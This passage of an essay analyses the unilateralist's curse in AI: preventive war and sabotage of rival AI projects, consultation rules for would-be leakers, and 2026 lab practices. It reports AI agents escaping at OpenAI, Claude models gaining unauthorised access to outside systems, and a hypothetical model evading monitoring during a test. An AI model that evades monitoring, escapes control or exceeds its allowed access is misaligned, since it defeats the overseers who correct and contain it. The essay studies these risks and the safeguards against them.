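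Many of the people who didn't use their codes had never seen them, so their inaction doesn't show restraint. In 2021, only 30 of LessWrong's 100 recipients opened the email with their codes, compared with 70 of the EA Forum's. In 2019, one user found the code in a spam folder after the exercise had ended. If half of all recipients never saw their codes, the failure rate among those who did was about 1 in 300.

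In 2022 a bug in the code that checked who could press the button let an account with no karma take the page down after about three hours. The organisers restored the page, and it went down again after the karma required to press the button had fallen to 200. About 335 users with more than 300 karma were active that day, and none of them took the page down, but some may have been waiting until more users could press the button, which would have made them harder to identify. One commenter said that he and a friend had fully intended to press it, but the first failure had spoiled the fun.

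Several users objected that the exercise has little to do with the curse. Taking down the page helps nobody, so the people who do it are usually pranksters or victims of a trick, whereas a unilateralist expects to do good. One user suggested donating $10,000 to charity if somebody pressed the button, so that there would be something to disagree about. A case closer to the real curse arose in 2019, when a user considered selling his power to take down the page and using the money for a good cause, but he consulted others and they talked him out of it. Other users pointed out that Petrov is famous for defying his instructions, while participants in the exercise faced public shame if they broke the rules.

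### The people who did nothing

Despite its faults, the Petrov Day exercise is the only one of these cases with a rough count of the people who could have acted. Someone who decides not to publish a discovery usually tells nobody, because describing the decision might reveal the discovery. Joseph Rotblat's silence about the atomic bomb in 1939 is known mainly because he talked about it decades later. OpenAI found it difficult even to ask other developers about unreleased copies of GPT-2, because the discussions touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

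The record of past releases is easy to misread. Suppose that twenty groups could each release a dangerous model and that each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. At least one will release it 88% of the time. An outsider who hears only about the releases may conclude that AI developers are reckless, although nine in ten hold back on average. The outsider would be right to worry about the next model but would have mistaken the cause. Making the average developer somewhat more careful would help less than the outsider expects, because the release depends on the least careful one.

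The missing evidence could also favour those who want to act, because some of the people who kept quiet may have been wrong to do so. An engineer who said nothing about a flaw that later hurt people is just as likely to be missing from the record as one who wisely kept a dangerous method secret. A list of known cases therefore can't establish whether people act alone too often or too seldom. Even the visible acts are poorly counted. Lubrano notes that nobody has compiled a comprehensive worldwide database of attacks on technology, and that existing databases often misclassify them.

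Individual cases are more useful as evidence of how decisions go wrong and what can change them. The horsepox paper shows that an author can get past one cautious gatekeeper by going to another. The OpenAI vote shows that a majority can rely on one person's evidence. Leahy's week of conversations shows that someone who disagrees with a safety decision can be persuaded to respect it, and can discover a basic factual mistake while talking it through.

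Leahy may be unusually persuadable, though. He announced his plan weeks in advance and asked for objections, which someone determined to act would have had little reason to do. Nobody would have had the chance to change his mind if he had quietly released the model in June. He could also have quietly deleted it, and then nobody would know he had the choice.

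## States that fear a rival's superintelligence

Connor Leahy could discuss his plan with OpenAI because neither had much to fear from the other. A government that expects a rival to build a superintelligence is in a worse position because it fears the people who know most about the project, and it may decide to attack while it still can.

### Why fighting now can look better than bargaining later

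A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states may fight anyway. They keep secrets about their strength and determination, and have an incentive to lie about them. They also can't always commit themselves to keeping a bargain, and Fearon thinks this leads to preventive war.

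Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100. If they divide it according to their chances of winning a war, each gets 50. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth only 40 on average and both prefer to share. Now suppose that one of them will have a superintelligence next year and would then win 95% of the time. The other can expect only 5 if it waits, so attacking now looks better. The rising state would promise to go on sharing equally, since that would spare it a war, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

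In practice the threatened state doesn't know whether the shift in power will happen. Write *g* for the chance that it will, *L* for the share the state would then lose, and *c* for the cost of attacking. Attacking looks better than waiting if

gL > c

In the example *L* is 45 and *c* is 10, so the state would attack if it put the chance of the shift above 22%. If both sides had nuclear weapons and a war would cost it 60, it wouldn't attack even if it were certain of the shift. If war still cost 10 and the rival could somehow guarantee it a share of 30, it would attack only if it put the chance above 50%.

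Levy, a political scientist, writes that even a limited shift in power can trigger an attack, especially when a rival is about to cross an important military threshold, such as getting nuclear weapons. Concessions may not help. Powell (2006) showed that the same problem arises when states bargain over something that affects their future power, as they did over Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Similarly, a country that gave up its best AI chips in return for a promise would lose some of its power to enforce that promise.

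The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

### America's atomic monopoly

The United States faced a choice of this kind after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and expected the Soviet Union to build them too. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

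Some people spoke more bluntly about using or threatening force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often campaigned for peace, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for saying that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

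The case for attacking rested on the forecasts that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs to devastate the United States, and that it would then use them or get its way by threatening to. It was hard to predict when the Soviet Union would have these weapons. A CIA report of September 1949 still gave the middle of 1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Anyone who had put off an attack until the last safe moment to prevent that test would have waited too long.

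In early 1950 Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. His team expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs by the middle of 1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. They still rejected preventive war, because they thought an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also expected many Americans to find such an attack repugnant.

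Later estimates put the Soviet arsenal at about 150 bombs in 1954, close to the forecast. But the expected war never came. Luck may be part of the reason, since the two countries came close to war over Cuba in 1962. Still, attacking the Soviet Union in 1950 because it would soon be able to destroy American cities would probably have been wrong, even though that prediction was correct.

The United States may also have come closer to attacking than its public statements suggest. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think. However, the episode is weak evidence about the unilateralist's curse, because only the president could order an attack, so even the most alarmed general couldn't start one alone.

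### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of a rival's AI could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect no great power to stand by while a rival builds a superintelligence, because the AI would endanger other states whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. States would disable one another's most threatening AI projects, and each would hold back because it expected this. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

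MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The sabotage would start with spying and become steadily more open. Hackers or blackmailed employees might corrupt a rival's training data so that its new model performed poorly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. A country could bury its data centres to protect them, but construction might take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

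*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several ways to keep such a standoff stable. States would explain in advance how they would respond to different threats, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They would also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja hope these measures would delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something safer.

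Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubt that a state could tell when to act. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM.

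Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends heavily on good information, because states would attack based on what they believed a rival was doing. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as useful cover for sabotage, but it also means that a country could take sabotage meant as a warning for an accident, or blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake.

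It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' best candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human help. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that this might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months or years, and that vague threats can still deter. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

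Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country could approach the threshold by enlarging its project little by little, so that no single step seemed worth a fight. Something like this may already be happening, since METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic suggests that the company has gone some way towards the threshold without any obvious moment for a rival to intervene.

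The threat might not deter anyone even if the threshold were clear. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on and hope its project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined country towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. They also doubt that any country would carry on whatever the risk. Their answer is plausible, but slowing a race would achieve less than the stalemate that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

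Finally, sabotage could lead to war. One counterargument Delaney lists is that a country would probably start with small attacks, which would leave time to negotiate. He also gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China feels threatened. He puts the chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and in that case a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as intended.

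The same odds give a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. These are one person's guesses, and such a confrontation might stop short of war. But on these odds, the United States, a nuclear power, would press on under attack two times for every three times the threat worked.

### What would make an attack more likely

RAND has also studied open attacks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the study lists the most important factors as the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict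 with the rival is inevitable. Attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state with AGI would have less to fear than a state without it, but it would know what AGI could do and might have better weapons with which to strike.

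Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power as far as many people expect. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that it probably won't free any country from the threat of nuclear attack. Even a country with a perfect missile defence would have to worry about bombs that an enemy had smuggled in, as drugs are. A first strike to disarm a nuclear rival would also have to work almost perfectly without having been realistically tested. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind has less to lose than it thinks, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival would still bring it enormous harm.

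But Karl Mueller, another contributor, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is. Import AI warns that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them readier to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects many of them to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also lead them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. It says a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, particularly if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Campaigners for a treaty therefore have to convince governments of the danger without encouraging them to strike first.

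Some American experts now openly discuss attack. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American policymakers use a simulated scenario to work out when and how they might prevent China from building AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, later said that American agencies should assess what intelligence they would need to justify espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and the blogger ludditus quotes the report in *Look who wants to start another war!*.

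It is sensible to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to act on, since officials will probably judge this better than they would in a crisis. But Chinese officials can read such proposals too. Critch objects that when companies plan pivotal acts, the plan frightens rivals long before anyone carries it out, and the same objection applies here. Mueller adds that a preventive war is usually illegal, whereas a war to forestall an imminent attack may be legal.

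Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Diplomacy has also begun. In May, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

Other researchers look for ways to make an attack seem unnecessary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. This would be hard, and might need technical breakthroughs, if the rivals were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it against them, but partial assurance might be enough if they were only worried. Delaney suggests the possibility of building American AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts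 to replace these systems with ones that would help. The United States may not want to restrict itself that much, and its rivals would need some way to check that the systems behaved as promised.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whoever wins the race.

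### How far the curse applies

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that any rival that thinks a project too risky will sabotage it. This is a unilateralist situation, because the most alarmed rival decides for the rest. The treaty that Yudkowsky wants would require a joint decision, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) each state judges for itself.

Suppose five states would each attack if they put the chance of a ruinous shift in power above 22%, as in the earlier example. The true chance is 10%, and each state's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Any one state would wrongly attack 11% of the time, but at least one of the five would do so 44% of the time. If they averaged their estimates, the average would exceed 22% only 0.3% of the time.

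Pooling therefore prevents most of the attacks that come from misjudging the danger, but it can't correct a state that judges the danger accurately and still gains by attacking. Suppose all five states correctly agree on 10%, and one of them could secretly stop the rival's project at a loss of only 4. It would gain by going ahead, because a 10% chance of losing 45 is worse than a certain loss of 4.

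States struggling for power also lack the shared aim that the curse requires, because what one state loses another gains. For the world as a whole, an attack in this example only adds the harm of fighting, though it could still do good if it kept a brutal government from dominating everyone else.

States have much more in common if the danger is that nobody will be able to control the AI. The country building it would die with the rest, so it should want to hear any evidence that its project is unsafe. Even then, governments may disagree about how much risk to accept, and sharing evidence can't settle that. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that leaders who find defeat unbearable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, just as some people said during the Cold War that they would rather be dead than communist.

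States also have reasons to mislead one another when they pool their estimates. A state that is behind may exaggerate its readiness to attack, and one that is ahead may hide its progress. Inspections would help, because a government could rely on them without trusting its rival's word.

The first state to act may not be the most alarmed. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would cost so little that an attacker might try them even with a tiny chance of success. Cheap methods also increase the number of states that could act. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, perhaps rightly, that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who did it. But a government that has just lost its largest data centre will want to retaliate, and if there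 are several suspects, it may choose the wrong one.

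## Rules of consultation that work at speed

Colleagues, companies and regulators who mostly want the same outcome can pool their judgement more easily than rival governments, which have strong reasons to mislead one another. But someone who expects takeoff within weeks won't wait for the group to invent a procedure, so the group needs to agree on one beforehand.

### What a good rule needs

A rule that restrains a lone actor in a hurry without giving everyone a veto has to work quickly, bring in a variety of views, and allow no refusal to be final.

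A fast consultation has to give an answer by a fixed time, even if some people never reply. Suppose someone expects takeoff in three weeks on average, with the same chance of it starting each day. By her own forecast, she has a 13% chance of losing the opportunity if she waits three days and a 28% chance if she waits a week. In the earlier model of five people who share half their errors, a majority vote would still beat acting separately if it took less than about six days, so even she has time for a short consultation.

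The people she consults should be varied enough to make different mistakes from hers. At least one of them should expect takeoff much later than she does. Others should know about something besides AI, such as how regulators respond to warnings.

A consultation process has no final refusals if any one person's "no" either expires or can be overruled. One person can still call a temporary halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the whole factory without fear of punishment. It also praises rocket launches, where a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Both work well because engineers can look at the problem and then start again.

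### Four designs

The simplest design is a fixed short delay, say three days, during which the person asks three outside advisers and goes ahead only if at least two agree. Anyone can adopt this rule without permission. Its weakness is that people choose their own advisers. If many people could take the same action, one of them will probably find two advisers who approve.

A standing panel avoids this problem because everyone asks the same people. The table compares the two designs when twenty employees could each leak the same file. Everyone's errors are independent, as in the earlier examples, and harmful leaks (worth −1) are as common as good ones (worth +1).

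| Rule for twenty employees | Harmful leak happens | Good leak happens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 97% | Over 99.9% | 0.02 |
| Each asks three advisers of their own | 19% | Over 99.9% | 0.40 |
| All ask the same panel of three | 7% | 93% | 0.43 |
| All ask the same panel of five | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |

If a three-day wait destroyed 13% of the opportunities, the panel of five would still gain 0.41. To answer quickly, the panel should treat silence as an abstention. If only three of its five members reply in time, the chance that they approve a harmful leak rises from about 3% to 7%, a small enough increase to accept for a prompt answer. A panel costs money, though, and its members have to keep secrets. Members who work together for years may also start to make the same mistakes.

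Triggers agreed in advance are faster still, because people decide when to act before the emergency begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far. The limit is already set, so nobody has to choose it in a panic. Good triggers also cover when to stand down. For example, Rotblat might have left Los Alamos sooner if he had written down a condition for leaving when he joined. But triggers can't cover every situation, and people can game them or choose the wrong thing to measure.

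The remaining design is a protected channel through which an employee can warn a regulator about a danger without being punished. This passes the decision to someone with more authority and usually more information. If there is only one recipient, the channel fails the test of no final refusals, because that recipient can end the matter by doing nothing. The employee therefore needs the right to go to a second authority if the first hasn't answered by a set date.

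Nobody has to wait for a complete system before adopting a rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to missile inspections, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

### An employee who thinks takeoff is weeks away

Suppose an employee at an AI company finds an internal file showing that the company's newest model evaded monitoring during a test. She believes that the company will soon let the model train its successor and that takeoff will come in about three weeks. She wants to send the file to a newspaper. The file would prove the danger, but it also describes a training method that less careful rivals could copy.

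Under the short-delay rule, she phones her three advisers that evening: an employment lawyer, a former regulator and an AI researcher who expects takeoff to be decades away. She can describe the test without revealing the training method. The researcher may know a harmless explanation for the result, and the former regulator may know an official who could act within days. If two of the three still oppose the leak after three days, she doesn't send the file, though she can keep arguing.

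With a trigger, she wouldn't have to convince anyone about takeoff. Suppose the company had promised not to let a model that evaded monitoring train a successor until outside evaluators had examined the model. She would report that the model had evaded monitoring and ask whether work had stopped. If it hadn't, she could tell a regulator about the broken promise without sending the training method. But if the model's behaviour fell just short of the trigger, the rule would give her no grounds for going outside the company, even if she was right to be afraid.

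If there were a standing panel sworn to secrecy, a researcher who found an alarming test result could send it the whole file. The panel could also choose something between publication and silence. If three members voted to give the government the test result without the training method, and two voted to do nothing, the government would still get the warning. A colleague who found the same file would get the same answer, so the decision would no longer depend on which of them was more alarmed.

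A protected channel partly exists already. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects employees of AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. OpenAI supported the law, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on their response. A monthly update is reasonable for most complaints, but an employee who expects imminent takeoff might get her first one after the date on which she expects it. She would do better to go directly to the authorities, though the law doesn't promise that they will answer quickly either.

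She doesn't send the whole file to a newspaper on the first night under any of the four designs. Most of the good she hopes to do comes from the warning, and most of the harm comes from the training method. Even a brief conversation with someone else would probably show her that she can share the warning without the method.

### What companies tried in 2026

The evaluators that AI companies let in during 2026 resemble the outside advisers. In September, Amodei and Altman both promised them permanent access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations will check safety practices, report incidents and monitor things like how much AI research is done by AI.

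Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

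This arrangement is fairly fast because evaluators who already work inside a company don't need weeks to gain access, though a delayed report could reach the public too late. It offers less variety than the number of organisations suggests, because METR, whose estimates already influence many forecasts, works at both companies. Independent evaluators can look and warn but have no veto, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, so the company's refusal to listen is final.

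OpenAI has also proposed something like a trigger. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman named no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for violations. The commentator Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

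They suggested measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, when it learns from huge amounts of writing. A lower score means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

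Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but found three drawbacks to using perplexity. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when they practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, predicted text almost equally well, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

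Kaplan also warned that developers could worsen the figure without weakening the model. He added that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. He wants developers to also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly think that a simple limit for the next few months would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. It would at least be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, since it uses a definite number.

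The proposal could pass the test of speed, but only once developers agree on a number. Kaplan's reply improved the proposal's variety, because a rival had every reason to look for faults and published them within days. The limits would pass the test of no final refusals only if each developer promised to stop regardless of what the others did, and even then the least careful one could carry on. OpenAI says developers need shared rules so careful companies don't fall behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Lehane proposes starting with voluntary standards and having Congress make safety requirements compulsory, which would take the choice away from individual companies.

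American companies also face a legal obstacle to agreeing among themselves. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the four men's companies, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable.

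The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They oppose "collective restraint" by private agreement, and their lead lawyer argues that such agreements leave safety to self-serving companies. Their objection is partly about who gets a vote. The September exchange was quick, but it involved four men who run competing AI companies, and no outsider could overrule them.

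Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems a sensible middle course because it could distinguish between companies that share evidence of danger and companies that agree to sell less, whereas a broad exemption might protect both. Competitors can also break antitrust law by coordinating through a third party, so a panel run by a regulator would be safer than a private one.

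While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Either company could have published its findings alone, which made this a unilateralist situation. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

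They did publish the warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to adopt newer encryption immediately, and the two companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027. People can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, just as the employee's warning would be useful without the training method.

Consulting the government brought in people with different expertise. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the NSA isn't a neutral adviser, because it also breaks foreign codes and might want to keep some weaknesses secret. Outsiders can't judge how fast the process was, because the companies won't give the exact dates of their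 discoveries. The companies also didn't explain what would have happened if they and the government had disagreed about disclosure, so it is unclear whether the arrangement passes the test that no refusal is final.

Partial disclosure also caused alarm. The Financial Times reported the discoveries two days before the companies confirmed them. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as saying that he had been briefed on something, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The companies and the government could have reduced this confusion by preparing a joint statement to release as soon as the news leaked.

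Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so their restraint mainly gives others time to change their encryption.

### Rules for AI models

AI models could also take drastic action, and much faster than people. Microsoft AI published a draft code for its models in September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the code forbids the models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their role without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors.

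Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, a model that disagrees with its instructions may raise concerns, suggest alternatives, ask for authorisation or refuse to take part. It may not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because it thinks that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowers.

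Several of its reasons apply to any lone actor. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, such as whether something suspicious has an innocent explanation or whether others are already dealing with it. It often can't check a claim, take time to think or consult a trusted colleague. Someone may also be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention.

Another reason is that copies of a model are much more likely than people to make the same mistakes, because they all have the same weights. If a model wrongly decided to intervene in one conversation in a million, a hundred million conversations would produce about a hundred wrong interventions. Asking another copy for a second opinion would add little independent judgment.

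Anthropic accepts that its rule will sometimes stop Claude from doing something good. It still thinks the rule is worthwhile because nobody can yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to trust it to act against instructions. The rule also doesn't give Claude a veto, since people can do the work themselves or use another system if Claude refuses.

Written rules don't guarantee that models will obey them. After AI agents escaped at OpenAI, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A rule that a model must accept shutdown also helps only if someone realises in time that the model should be shut down. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance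 until July.

### People who won't ask

One objection to all these designs is that the people most likely to act are the least likely to consult. Someone who is certain that no time remains will see a three-day delay as a trap, and someone who expects to be told no has a reason not to ask.

Even a few people who skip consultation can greatly raise the risk. If eighteen of the twenty employees use the panel of five and two ignore it, the chance of a harmful leak rises from 3% to 31%. If those two also overrate the leak by one unit, it rises to 76%. Voluntary consultation therefore can't be the only protection against a step that many people could take.

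For some steps, a company can enforce consultation by technical means. It could encrypt a model's weights so that copying them out required any three of five keys, held by people in different departments. A release would then need a majority vote that nobody could skip, and no single keyholder could block it. Restricting access also helps, as with the cryptographic findings. Cutting the number of employees who could leak a harmful secret from twenty to four would roughly halve the risk, even if none of them consulted anyone.

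Neither measure works on information someone already knows, but a leaker usually needs help from others. A newspaper, for example, can take three days to consult outside experts before it prints a secret, whether or not its source consulted anyone.

Good rules also give people in a hurry selfish reasons to consult. An employee who uses a protected channel keeps her job, and advisers can help her make a warning more convincing. She is more likely to believe this if she agreed to the procedure months earlier, before she thought time was short. Leahy invited objections to his GPT-2 release because he wanted to be right, and many people tempted by drastic action probably want that too.

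Some people will never consult others, and a few don't need anyone's cooperation. Someone can attack an AI developer without an access key, a newspaper willing to publish or a colleague's help, so preventing such attacks is up to the police and anyone who notices the warning signs.
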